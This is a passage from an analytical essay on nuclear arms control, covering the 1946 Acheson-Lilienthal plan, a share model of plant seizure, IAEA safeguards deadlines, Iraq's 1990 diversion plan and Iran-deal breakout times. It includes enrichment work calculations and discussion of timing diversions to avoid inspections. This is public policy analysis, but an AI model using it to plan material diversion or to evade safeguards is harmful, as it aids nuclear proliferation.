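Much of that growth came from the arms race, which the plan was supposed to prevent. But the plan would have required large plants too, because the Authority would have had to match national atomic power roughly kilowatt for kilowatt. Hanford's three reactors together were rated at about 750,000 kilowatts of heat and made about 20 kilograms of plutonium a month at their best. In proportion, a million kilowatts of heat would yield about 27 kilograms a month, which would cut the original 13 months to between 5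 and 6. A seizure would therefore give less warning as the Authority made more atomic power available, unless the Authority divided the work among more countries.

Thermonuclear weapons, which get much of their energy from the fusion of light atoms, reduced the number of bombs needed. Barnard and colleagues wrote in 1946 that maintaining fusion reactions on earth was "certainly not possible" in the immediate future. But they meant continuous reactions like those in the sun, and a bomb needs only a brief one. A group under Oppenheimer had recognised in 1942 that such a bomb might be possible. American officials treated it as a long-term project until the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, as Wellerstein (2026) recounts in *The unredacted General Advisory Committee report on the hydrogen bomb*.

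The United States exploded its first thermonuclear device in November 1952. Its blast equaled about 10 million tons of TNT, more than twice the combined power of the 170 bombs in the American stockpile in 1949. Three weapons of that size might influence a war as much as 20 or more of the 1945 type. A country that had never built one would still need years of development, so this change matters most for governments that already have a design.

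With all three changes, making the material takes only a few days and conversion accounts for nearly all of the 1.1 months. Keeping stocks small would then give other countries almost no extra time. Their warning would depend on how far the seizing country had got with its weapon design and non-nuclear parts before the seizure.

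## How spreading the plants was meant to make seizure pointless

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed a strategic balance among countries with similar plants. A government that seized the plants on its soil would gain little because other governments could seize the plants on theirs, so a short warning would matter less to them.

The board relied on the plants and materials within other countries' borders, rather than on force, to protect the Authority's plants in any one country. United Nations soldiers might guard the plants, but they would be little more than a token against the host country's army. Spreading the plants would also keep the major powers roughly equal if the United Nations or the Authority collapsed without any attack.

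A country that took over a plant in response to another country's seizure would use it to make bombs. In its chapter on the transition to international control, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says Americans would have clear danger signals and "time, if we take over the available facilities, to prepare for atomic warfare". Nations would give up their bombs under the plan, but each major power could still take over plants to make new ones.

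### Where the plants would go

Dangerous plants would be distributed among countries primarily for security, and the board thought the Authority's charter would probably have to contain a systematic plan for locating them. The need for electricity came second, even though reactors that made plutonium would also produce power. A host country could choose the site within its borders to suit its own economy. The Authority might then hand over electricity at the plant, or deliver steam and let the host generate the electricity.

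The location of the safer reactors that ran on denatured fuel could depend on ordinary economics. The board suggested that countries bid for them. A country with plenty of coal or water power would offer little, and a country with expensive power would offer more. But the Authority would have to expand its own dangerous plants in step with these reactors. As demand for atomic power grew, it might have to build plants in places that had little use for the electricity, to keep the plants balanced among countries.

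Uranium deposits were harder to balance because nobody could choose where they lay. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* asks which mines the Authority should run when the world did not need every mine's output, and how it could keep stocks of fissile material from growing large in one nation and small in another. The board admitted that these questions were not simple but believed they had practical answers.

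In 1946 there was no balance, because Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were all in the United States. The board acknowledged that other nations had to rely on America's peaceful intentions or start secret programmes. It thought that nations afraid of the United States would feel safer only as the Authority built similar plants within their borders. But each new host would be another government with a working plant to seize. Countries without plants would have no way to respond to a seizure, and the board promised only that none of the "major powers" need feel insecure.

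### How long the others could wait

A simple model shows how much time the balance would give. Suppose that all plants are equal and that the seizing country has a share s of them, which it turns to bomb material at once. The other hosts take over their own plants after a delay of d months and then act together. After T months, the seizing country's output is proportional to s × T and the others' to (1 − s) × (T − d). The others have made more if

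d < T × (1 − s/(1 − s))

If T is 12 months, in line with the board's estimate of a year or more, and four countries each host a quarter of the plants, the limit is 8 months. If each country's plants make 10 kilograms of plutonium a month, as in the earlier example, the seizing country has 120 kilograms after a year. The other three together make 30 kilograms a month and can match that in four months, which leaves them eight months to decide.

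| Equal hosts | Share of each | Longest delay for the others |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0 months |
| 3 | 33% | 6 months |
| 4 | 25% | 8 months |
| 5 | 20% | 9 months |
| 10 | 10% | 10.7 months |

If only two countries host plants, the one that moves second never catches up. A third host adds six months, but going from five hosts to ten adds less than two months and doubles the number of governments that might attempt a seizure.

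A country could also enlarge its share by force. If it began with 25 per cent of the plants, overran a neighbour and captured another 15 per cent intact, its share would rise to 40 per cent and the others would have 4 months instead of 8. Bombing half of the others' plants at the outset would raise its share by the same amount. Out of every 100 original plants, the seizing country would be running 25 and the others 37.5, the same ratio as 40 to 60.

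The 8 months also depend on all three other hosts responding. If only two respond, they have 6 months. If only one responds, it has no time, because it has the same capacity as the seizing country and starts later. An alliance that splits over whether to respond can therefore lose the race even though its members have most of the world's plants.

The model also assumes that the seizing country has no head start. If it had secretly accumulated 80 kilograms of plutonium, two months of world output in this example, it would have 200 kilograms after a year, and the others would have to start within about 5 months to overtake it by then.

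Comparing totals after a year also leaves out the earlier months. If the other countries wait two months, they match the seizing country's plutonium a month later. But if each country builds its own bombs, and each bomb again takes 6 kilograms of plutonium and a further month of work, the seizing country has four bombs before any other country has one. The balance makes seizure pointless only if four bombs are too few to win a war, force a surrender or destroy the other countries' plants.

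### Quotas and the Soviet objections

The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) defined seizure as the open removal of declared peaceful activities from the control agency's effective authority. The commission's scientific committee considered stocks of concentrated nuclear fuel the most dangerous thing to lose, because a country could turn them into weapons quickly and in fairly small plants. The plants that produced this fuel were the next most dangerous to lose. A mine would help only a country that already had one of those plants, which suggests that the location of the plants mattered more to the balance between countries than the uneven spread of uranium.

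The committee recognised that wide dispersal and minimal stocks would limit what a country could capture in a single seizure. But the UN Atomic Energy Commission thought that no technical measure was likely to stop a nation that had decided on aggression. It regarded the main questions as political and gave them only preliminary consideration. It left for later the question of whether to provide for damaging or destroying plants before a country could seize them. Demolition would leave the aggressor with no plants to run, whereas the strategic balance only gives other countries similar plants. But the plants would be supplying electricity, and few governments would welcome explosives that an international official could set off under their power stations.

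By 1949 the majority on the Commission had settled on quotas as the method of distribution. The United Nations' *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1949) includes a British list of the majority plan's essential points, among them a treaty setting quotas for production plants and other dangerous facilities. Entries in the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) show that the idea also extended to mining and nuclear fuel. But in the UN's published records of the General Assembly's First Committee, a speaker listed the location of plants and the distribution of quotas among very important questions that still had no solution. The Commission had already announced an impasse in May 1948, when it said in the *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948) that it could not prepare a draft treaty.

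Soviet delegates had a more basic objection, which was that a ban on the bomb should come before any system of control. Their draft convention of June 1946 would have required its members to stop making atomic weapons and to destroy all stocks within three months of its entry into force. Andrei Gromyko defended this position at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). He argued that control made sense only as a way of enforcing a prohibition, so nations had to agree on the prohibition first. He answered the objection that a country might break such a promise by saying that the same was true of every treaty.

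Gromyko also described Baruch's version of the plan as "a sort of international trust", controlled by the United States and run by American financial and industrial monopolies. If he was right about who would control it, equal numbers of plants would not guarantee equal treatment. The Authority's managers could give Soviet plants slower designs or smaller stocks, and Soviet officials might find out only after a breakdown. The board had proposed recruiting staff from many nations and having a United Nations body, perhaps the Security Council, oversee the Authority. These were reasonable safeguards, but in the early years nearly all the engineers experienced with such plants would have been American, British or Canadian.

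The share model shows a problem that better management would not have solved. Suppose the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China each had a fifth of the plants. This would look safe to Washington, because the other four would have 9 months to respond to a Soviet seizure. It would look much less safe to Moscow if the other four might act together, since they would have 80 per cent of the plants and the Soviet Union could never catch up. Giving each side half would be fairer, but it would leave both with no time to spare. A strategic balance works when many independent powers would unite against whichever one broke the rules, but by 1948 the major powers were dividing into two camps.

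Some delegates in the General Assembly debates preferred to keep quotas and drop international ownership. That would limit each nation's share but remove the danger signal that the ownership rule provides. In the model, every month of unnoticed production adds a month to d.

### The years before the balance existed

The United States would begin the transition with every plant and all the bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* presents this to American readers as an advantage, because a breakdown before the balance existed would leave the United States in "a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". In the model, a country with all the plants has a share of 1, and the others cannot match it, however quickly they respond.

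The transition would probably have lasted years. If, for example, the United States started with three equal plants and the Authority completed one more of the same size abroad each year, half of the capacity would still be American after three years. The rest of the world, acting together, could not outproduce the United States until the fourth foreign plant opened, and it would then need several years to offset any remaining American stockpile.

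The board fixed only part of the timetable. Control of raw materials had to come first, because everything else depended on it, and the charter might require the Authority to certify that it had this control before it took on certain other functions. The board left negotiators to decide when the United States would stop making bombs, hand over its plants or give up its stockpile. The board thought the order of these steps might decide whether nations accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked.

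That separation is hard to maintain if the plan's security comes from the balance. During the transition, other countries would have to obey the ownership rule before they had any of the protection the rule was supposed to bring. They would admit the Authority's geologists and abandon their own atomic plants while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet Union started its first reactor in December 1946, and under the rule it would have had to surrender that reactor to the Authority or shut it down.

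American and British officials saw an equal risk in the United States destroying its bombs first, because if the control system then failed, a country that had kept a secret programme would be ahead. In the six-power talks that the United Nations recorded in August 1949, the British delegate, Alexander Cadogan, said that countries with atomic weapons needed protection before they would give them up, and that there would be no prohibition until a control system had proved effective. Semyon Tsarapkin, for the Soviet Union, proposed two conventions, one on prohibition and one on control, that would take effect simultaneously. This was closer to the Western position than the Soviet draft of 1946, but it did not solve the problem of timing, because a government can renounce its bombs in a day, while an international agency needs years to build and staff reactors. The talks ended in November, and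 Wu notes that the first Soviet atomic explosion had by then changed their character.

In *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy* (1948), the British physicist P. M. S. Blackett opposed the American proposals, arguing that they asked the Soviet Union to make its main concessions early and the United States to make its own late. The Soviet Union would open its territory to surveys, which would also reveal targets for bombers, and would give up the chance to develop atomic weapons. In return, the Americans would promise to dispose of their own weapons later.

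Blackett also thought that atomic power might be worth more to the Soviet Union than to the United States, which already had abundant energy. A rule that put strategic considerations before power needs would then hurt the Soviet Union more. If it wanted twice as many reactors as its quota allowed, a majority of other nations could refuse on grounds of balance, while the same quota might never limit the United States. His argument assumed that atomic electricity would soon be cheap and important, which proved too optimistic for the 1940s and 1950s.

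His criticism of the timing is more persuasive because it does not depend on American bad faith. A Soviet government had to consider what would happen if the plan collapsed halfway, just as the board had done for the United States, and the position the board considered favourable to the United States was unfavourable to the Soviet Union. Blackett's military views weaken the point somewhat, since he doubted that the atomic bombs of the time could alone defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union. If he was right, the American lead during the transition was less dangerous than Soviet diplomats made it sound, although it would have become dangerous if it had lasted long enough for the stockpile to grow.

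### Whether the ability to rearm can deter

The strategic balance is an early version of a more general idea, that countries without nuclear weapons can still deter one another if each is able to build them. The American writer Jonathan Schell made the fullest case for it in *The Abolition* (1984). He argued that countries could give up their weapons because nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to make them. If one country cheated, its victims could use that knowledge to rebuild their own weapons and retaliate, so that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". Critics of disarmament usually treat the permanence of this knowledge as a reason to keep weapons, since a cheat could otherwise coerce the countries that had disarmed.

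Schell's agreement would abolish nuclear weapons but let nations remain at an agreed level of readiness to make them again. It would also limit conventional forces to defensive roles and permit defences against nuclear attack. Such defences could not stop thousands of warheads, but they might stop the few that a cheat could hide or build in a hurry, and so give others time to rearm. In the share model, defences raise the number of bombs a seizing country needs before its lead is useful, so four bombs that might be enough against an undefended country might be far too few against a defended one.

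The economist Thomas Schelling, who had studied nuclear strategy since the 1950s, doubted that a disarmed world would be calm. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), he imagined a dozen or so countries on high alert, with regularly drilled plans to rebuild their weapons at short notice, commandeer aircraft or missiles to deliver them, and strike one another's nuclear facilities. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", he wrote, because each government would fear that another had already begun to rearm, and whoever got the first few weapons could use them to coerce its rivals or stop them from catching up.

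The two-month example supports his argument. The seizing country has four bombs before anyone else has one, and the other countries' plants are obvious targets because they are large and in known places. A government that understands this will want to take over its own plants at the first sign of trouble rather than spend eight months deciding, and its neighbours will see the takeover as the start of a seizure. The balance gives governments a long time to respond only if they are confident that a rival will not use its early lead against them.

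Defenders of Schell can reply that a disarmed world should be compared with the world as it is. Countries with nuclear missiles can destroy one another within an hour, and a false alarm might lead a government to launch them. In a disarmed world, a false alarm would lead a government to restart a factory. That is dangerous too, but it takes weeks, during which inspectors can visit and governments can talk before anyone has died. Schelling would answer that existing arsenals also make governments cautious. Submarines can retaliate even after a surprise attack, so a country that has them gains little by striking first, whereas a country that relies on a few reactors could lose its whole deterrent on the first day.

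How dangerous the race would be therefore depends on how much a small lead is worth, and an agreement could try to reduce that advantage. Schelling made this argument in *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962), writing that disarmament changes military potential without eliminating it and that its designers should try to make a rush to rearm unattractive. Dispersed and well-protected plants would help, because an attacker could not be sure of destroying them all. Lengthening every country's path to a bomb would also help, provided that no country could secretly shorten its own. Under the 1946 plan, however, protecting plants against bombing would also make them harder to recover from a host government that had seized them.

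The 1946 plan differs from the world Schelling described in an important way: nations would not run the plants. The Authority's foreign staff would probably notice any preparations for a takeover made inside the plants. But the board expected governments to take over their plants in an emergency, and a government that wanted to do so quickly would need its own plans and trained crews outside them. It would need the same plans and crews to seize its plants first, so neighbours who discovered them could not tell whether it meant to start a crisis or respond to one.

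## The IAEA's detection deadlines

Under the NPT, nations keep their own nuclear plants, and the IAEA, founded in 1957, checks their accounts of nuclear material. Treaty members without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. The agreement's stated aims are the "timely detection" of any diversion of a significant quantity of that material and deterrence through the risk of early detection.

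Operators record the nuclear material that enters, leaves and stays in each part of a plant. Inspectors compare these records with the government's reports, count and measure the material themselves, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody moved it between visits. A shortfall does not prove diversion, because measurements of liquids, powders and gases are never exact.

The board wanted the tightest control over raw materials, but the IAEA's full procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. The standard agreement therefore leaves mines outside routine inspection. Since 1997 governments have been able to accept an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and requires reports on uranium mines.

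### From one bomb's worth of material to an inspection schedule

"Timely" and "significant" had no agreed numerical definitions until 1977, when the IAEA's technical advisers proposed some. Cochran notes that they offered these as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

The calculation starts with the significant quantity, which the current edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It is larger than the amount in a finished bomb because it allows for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, compared with about 6 in the Nagasaki bomb.

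Conversion time is the time a country would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA assumes that the country already has the necessary factories, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts. The estimate excludes the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. Plutonium metal needs only casting and machining, but plutonium in used reactor fuel must first be extracted from intensely radioactive waste, and low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment.

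The IAEA then sets a timeliness detection goal, which is the target maximum time between a diversion and its detection. In the previous edition of its glossary, the IAEA (2002) gave three such goals and said that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The goals determine how often inspectors visit.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
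| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Compounds and mixtures of either, not irradiated in a reactor | as for the metals | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either material in irradiated fuel | as for the metals | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (10 tonnes if natural, 20 if depleted) | 3–12 months | 1 year |
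| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The definition of detection time changed between the 2001 and 2022 editions, but the quantities and conversion times did not. In 2001, detection time was the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its detection. In 2022, it was an estimate of the time available to detect a step toward a bomb. The 2022 edition also drops the entry for the timeliness goals and gives no figures for them, although its entry on inspection frequency still refers to them.

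The IAEA shares little of the board's confidence in denaturing plutonium. Its 8-kilogram figure applies to all plutonium except the rare kind that is at least 80 per cent plutonium-238, so adding plutonium-240 would not move a stock into a safer category. The IAEA still applies the idea to uranium, assuming that a country would need months of further work if its material were below the 20 per cent enrichment threshold.

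Even with a monthly goal, inspectors could often miss a diversion until the metal parts were ready. If they came on a fixed date each month, a government could take plutonium metal the day after a visit and finish the parts at least two weeks before the next one. If they came at random, once a month on average, the chance of a visit in any 10 days would be about 28 per cent. The government could no longer choose a safe moment, but it would still have better than even odds of finishing before inspectors arrived.

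Continuous monitoring can reveal a removal before the next visit, provided that someone reviews the data and the host government does not cut the connection to headquarters. At the end of 2013, the IAEA had 278 cameras and radiation monitors sending data to headquarters from 123 facilities, according to its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

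### Longer deadlines for some countries

The IAEA bases its standard goals on the assumption that a country might have secret plants ready to process whatever it diverts. It may allow more time for detection where it has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A government that diverted used fuel but had no plant for extracting the plutonium would have to build one first, which would give inspectors more time.

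The IAEA reaches this conclusion only for countries that have accepted the additional protocol, and reviews it every year. It first reached the conclusion in 1999. By August 2014, 53 countries each had an inspection plan designed for the country as a whole, and inspectors could make fewer or less intensive checks at some of their plants than the standard criteria required.

The agency has since extended this kind of planning. Its staff map every technically plausible route by which a country could obtain one significant quantity of bomb-ready metal. One route might be to divert used fuel, extract the plutonium in a declared laboratory and turn it into metal at a secret site. The staff then set an objective for detecting each step and give some steps priority. They consider what the country could do rather than what it intends, as the board had wanted. For countries without the favourable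 conclusion, the IAEA said in 2014 that the standard criteria would remain the main basis for checks at declared plants.

Watching several steps gives inspectors several chances to detect a violation. If they had an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing each of three steps, they would notice at least one 87.5 per cent of the time. The chances are unlikely to be independent, however, because a government that is good at hiding one step is probably good at hiding the others. An alarm at the last step also leaves little time to respond.

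The greater risk is that the favourable conclusion is wrong. If the IAEA has missed a secret plant, it will relax its deadline in a country that can convert diverted material quickly. The additional protocol reduces this risk by letting inspectors go beyond declared nuclear sites, but the IAEA acknowledges that no safeguards system can provide absolute assurance.

### Why a year meant something different in 1946

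The longest IAEA goal is a year, and the board also estimated "a year or more". The two figures measure almost opposite things.

| | Board's estimate, 1946 | IAEA deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Open seizure of the Authority's plants | Hidden diversion from a national plant |
| Capability others fear | Enough weapons to influence a war | One bomb |
| Start of the period | The seizure, which others notice at once | The diversion, which inspectors have yet to notice |
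| Nature of the figure | Time the violator would need | Time inspectors may take |

If a state secretly diverts nuclear material, its neighbours' warning time is roughly the time needed to convert the material into bomb parts minus the time inspectors take to detect the diversion. If inspectors took as long as the IAEA's goals allow, they would discover a loss of plutonium metal about three weeks after the bomb parts were finished. They would discover a loss of irradiated fuel or low-enriched uranium just as the parts were finished if conversion took as long as the IAEA thinks it might, but it could be months afterwards if conversion was faster.

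Under the IAEA's assumptions, a system that only just met its goals would give no warning before a first bomb. It might still deter a government that expected to be punished afterwards. And if other countries fear an arsenal more than a single bomb, they could have a long warning. In the earlier example, a country making 10 kilograms of plutonium a month needed 13 months to build 20 weapons. If it diverted everything it made, it would have its first significant quantity after about 24 days. If inspectors took another month to notice, other countries would have about 11 months before the twentieth weapon.

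The IAEA deadlines also do not increase the time a violator would need to build a bomb, which the small stocks and scattered plants in the board's plan were meant to do. The NPT sets no limit on how much plutonium or enriched uranium a member may hold under inspection. If a government with a large stock expelled the inspectors, everyone would know immediately, but the remaining steps to a bomb might take only days or weeks.

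### Too long to catch a bomb-maker, too short for diplomacy

Cochran accepted the 7–10 day estimate for metal and supported it with an example from 1945. By his reconstruction, Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. He therefore found it puzzling that the IAEA allowed its inspectors a month.

He also argued that both periods were far too short for diplomacy. Within 10 days, or even a month, IAEA staff would have to confirm the diversion and write a report, the agency's governing board would have to refer the case to the UN Security Council, and governments would have to agree on pressure strong enough to stop the work. More frequent inspections would not solve this problem, because even if inspectors noticed the theft of plutonium metal within the hour, other governments would have little more than a week to act.

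Cochran thought the other rows of the table were too generous as well. The IAEA allows three months for irradiated fuel on the assumption that the country still has to extract the plutonium. A country that already runs a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium on a large scale, could divert the separated plutonium and convert it in one to three weeks.

The removal might also escape notice, because measurement errors at such plants are typically 0.5 to 1 per cent of the plutonium processed. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of power-reactor fuel a year extracts about 800 kilograms of plutonium, so the uncertainty is 4 to 8 kilograms, or up to one significant quantity. Cochran estimated that at a large commercial plant, the uncertainty could hide a loss of that size in about a month. Cameras and seals might still reveal a removal that would not show up in the accounts.

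He thought the significant quantities themselves were too large and wanted those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium cut by a factor of about eight. His organisation estimated that a skilled designer could make a one-kiloton bomb with 1 kilogram of plutonium, and that a less capable one would need about 6 kilograms for a 20-kiloton bomb. The 6-kilogram figure is much closer to the IAEA's. The choice of quantity therefore depends partly on whether the agency should plan for a country's first crude weapon or for the smallest bomb anyone could build.

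The IAEA says it based its goals on the time a bomb-maker would need. Its staff identified the steps from each material to a weapon and estimated how long they would take, assuming that a country might be able to carry them out. The IAEA also pointed out that its agreements require it to keep the number and intensity of inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards. Weekly visits to every plutonium store would be costly and intrusive, which may help explain the gap between 10 days and a month. None of this addresses Cochran's point about diplomacy, because the goals include no time for governments to respond.

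The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter had made a broader version of this argument in the 1970s, notably in his 1976 article *Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules*. Many governments then expected to extract plutonium from used fuel and burn it in ordinary power stations. Wohlstetter warned that a country could lawfully accumulate plutonium until it was within days of a bomb. Inspectors would have no violation to report until the country took the last step, and by then their alarm would come too late. He concluded that countries should not hold plutonium in a form close to bomb material, even under inspection.

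This remedy was narrower than the board's because it would forbid only the few activities closest to making a bomb and let nations keep their reactors. Countries that had planned to use plutonium as fuel could object that the NPT promised them the peaceful use of nuclear energy without discrimination.

In March 1978 the US Congress made timely warning a legal test in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, *Public Law 95-242* (1978). The test applied when another country wanted American consent to reprocess used fuel that had come from the United States, or to transfer more than 500 grams of the resulting plutonium. Officials had to judge whether consent would significantly increase the risk of proliferation. GAO, the congressional audit office, quotes the act as requiring them to give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would learn of a diversion "well in advance" of when the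 country could make a bomb.

This requirement would be very hard to satisfy for plutonium in a country without nuclear weapons if it were a purely technical test, because the conversion time is one to three weeks. Successive administrations also considered non-technical factors. GAO (1988), written at the request of Senator John Glenn, found this interpretation legally permissible but added that such factors should not override the need to assess whether the country could turn diverted material into a bomb.

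The United States also began to give some trading partners long-term consent in advance, so officials no longer had to judge each shipment separately. *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (Greenberg, 2019) describes 1978 to 1996 as a period of "systematic dismantling" of the standard.

The case for the flexible view is reasonable. The IAEA's conversion times assume that a country has secretly finished everything except the nuclear parts. An open society with no weapons programme would need much longer, and others might notice the preparations. But the case relies on judgements about a government's intentions, and advance consent granted on that basis may outlast the government.

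### Iraq's crash plan of 1990

Iraq planned the kind of diversion that the deadlines were meant to catch. Its research reactors ran on highly enriched uranium that came from France and the Soviet Union and was inspected by the IAEA. Iraq was also building calutrons to enrich uranium itself. But *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996), a report by the IAEA's director general, estimated that a device using this material would not have been available before late 1992.

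Iraq invaded Kuwait in early August 1990. In mid-August its leaders ordered a crash programme to extract the uranium from the reactor fuel, enrich some of it further and build a weapon within six months, according to Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*. Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Iraq timed the diversion of the fuel to follow the IAEA's routine visit in November 1990 and planned to reach the final stage of weapon-making by April 1991.

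According to NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, the IAEA estimated that Iraq could have recovered about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 alone. Even if all the recovered uranium had been 93 per cent enriched, it would have contained only about 23 kilograms of uranium-235. Iraq was therefore planning one bomb, or possibly two, with slightly less than one significant quantity, which supports Cochran's view that the threshold is too high.

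If Iraq had taken the fuel straight after the November visit, the next twice-yearly inspection would have been due around May 1991, a month after the planned completion date. Inspections every three months, the goal for irradiated fuel, would have revealed the loss in February, about two months before that date, and monthly inspections in December, about four months before it. The goals apply to a significant quantity at a single facility, and Iraq's smaller stock served two reactors, which may be why inspectors came less often. Cochran also notes that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept inspections less frequent than the goals.

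The plan soon fell behind and was several months late when American and allied bombing stopped the work in mid-January 1991. Albright judged that Iraq was unlikely to finish a device before that summer or the end of the year. On that schedule, even a visit in May would have given between one and seven months' warning, provided Iraq admitted the inspectors. A refusal would itself have been a danger signal.

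Iraq took longer than the IAEA's conversion times because it had not met the conditions on which they are based. It still had to enrich part of the uranium and complete a weapon design. The design nearing completion in early 1991 was about 120 centimetres across, but the missile that Iraq was adapting in the crash programme could only carry a weapon about 80 centimetres across. A better-prepared country would have been much faster. Albright estimated that Iraq could have finished a weapon within a few weeks of receiving enough highly enriched uranium if it had made all the other parts beforehand.

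The 1946 plan would probably have prevented this shortcut, because the research reactors it left to nations were to hold too little fuel to be useful for weapons. Iraq had lawfully collected almost enough fuel for a significant quantity while under inspection.

After the war, IAEA inspectors quickly found most of the safeguarded material. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) recounts that Iraqis had moved the irradiated uranium during the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland, and that they readily showed the inspectors where it was. The crash programme became known only after General Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in August 1995. Inspectors had checked the fuel in November 1990 and again in 1991 without learning what Iraq intended to do with it between those inspections.

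## Breakout time and the one-year standard in the Iran deal

Iraq's 1990 plan relied on a fixed amount of foreign fuel, but a country with a working enrichment plant can keep making material. Its neighbours therefore want to know its breakout time, which is how long it would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium or plutonium for one bomb. Breakout time became a main test of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal's American defenders said it would keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more.

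A breakout ends well short of a weapon. A country that uses uranium finishes with cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. It must still turn the gas into metal and build a working device around it. American estimates of when Iran could have a weapon include these steps, up to a device suitable for a test explosion (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee in October 2013 that Iran would need as much as a year to produce a weapon. Producing the material alone would have taken two to three months at the time.

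Officials did not always distinguish between the time Iran would need to produce the material for a bomb and the time it would need to build one. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz said in April 2015 that Iran would need at least a year to start producing nuclear arms if it broke the deal, according to JTA's *Moniz* (2015). Under the strict definition of breakout time, Iran would have only the material after a year, although it could have prepared the other parts of a bomb in the meantime.

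Breakout estimates also usually assume that the country uses plants inspectors already know about. Miller, whom Cochran quotes, distinguished three ways to misuse centrifuges: secretly making highly enriched uranium in an inspected plant, building a hidden plant, and openly taking over an inspected one. Miller used the word breakout only for the open takeover, which resembles the seizure that the board feared in 1946, except that the country already owns the plant. Outsiders cannot calculate how long a hidden plant would take unless they know what is in it. According to a Washington Institute analysis of the deal, however, any Iranian breakout would most likely happen at secret sites.

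### The work needed for one bomb

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The calculation gives each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, the fraction of it that is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. A plant splits its feed, F kilograms, into an enriched product, P, and depleted waste, W. The separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

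Work = P·V(product) + W·V(waste) − F·V(feed)

Breakout time is this work divided by the plant's capacity in SWU a year.

One significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. If a plant starts with natural uranium (0.711 per cent uranium-235) and leaves 0.3 per cent in the waste, it needs about 6,062 kilograms of feed and discards 6,035 to balance the uranium-235 going in and out. The value function used to calculate separative work is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying these values by the masses gives 49 + 34,828 − 29,517, or about 5,360 SWU. Starting with partly enriched uranium takes much less work.

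| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work still to do | Share of the full task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 100% |
| 3.67% enriched | 740 kg | 1,920 SWU | 36% |
| 20% enriched | 126 kg | 510 SWU | 10% |
| 60% enriched | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 2.4% |

Nearly two-thirds of the work is therefore done by the time uranium reaches 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power stations, and almost 98 per cent by the time it reaches 60 per cent. The percentages are misleading because 3.67 looks much closer to zero than to 90. The machines do most of their work on unwanted uranium-238, nearly all of which they remove early. Getting to 3.67 per cent means removing about 5,300 kilograms of material, whereas going from 60 to 90 per cent means removing only 14 kilograms.

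An operator with plenty of 3.67 per cent uranium could save more work by leaving more uranium-235 in the waste. If the waste contained 2 per cent uranium-235, enrichment would take about 980 SWU instead of 1,920, but would use twice as much feed. The 980 SWU is 82 per cent less work than starting from natural uranium, in line with Cochran's figure for a secret plant.

### How the deal held the time near a year

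Iran agreed the deal in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. The nuclear provisions of E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), or JCPOA, do not mention breakout time. They limit the quantities that determine it:

- For 10 years, Iran would have no more than 5,060 centrifuges installed for enrichment at its Natanz plant, all of them IR-1s, its oldest model.
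- For 15 years, it would not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent.
- For 15 years, it would keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride at that level, or the equivalent in other forms.
- For 15 years, it would neither enrich uranium nor keep nuclear material at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain.

A rough calculation shows how the limits worked together. If each IR-1 does 0.9 SWU of work a year, 5,060 of them do about 4,550 and would need 14 months to make one significant quantity from natural uranium. The permitted 300 kilograms of gas contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, of which only 7.4 are uranium-235, less than a third of what a bomb would need by the IAEA's measure. Using that stock first and making up the rest from natural uranium would reduce the work to about 4,400 SWU and the time to 11.6 months.

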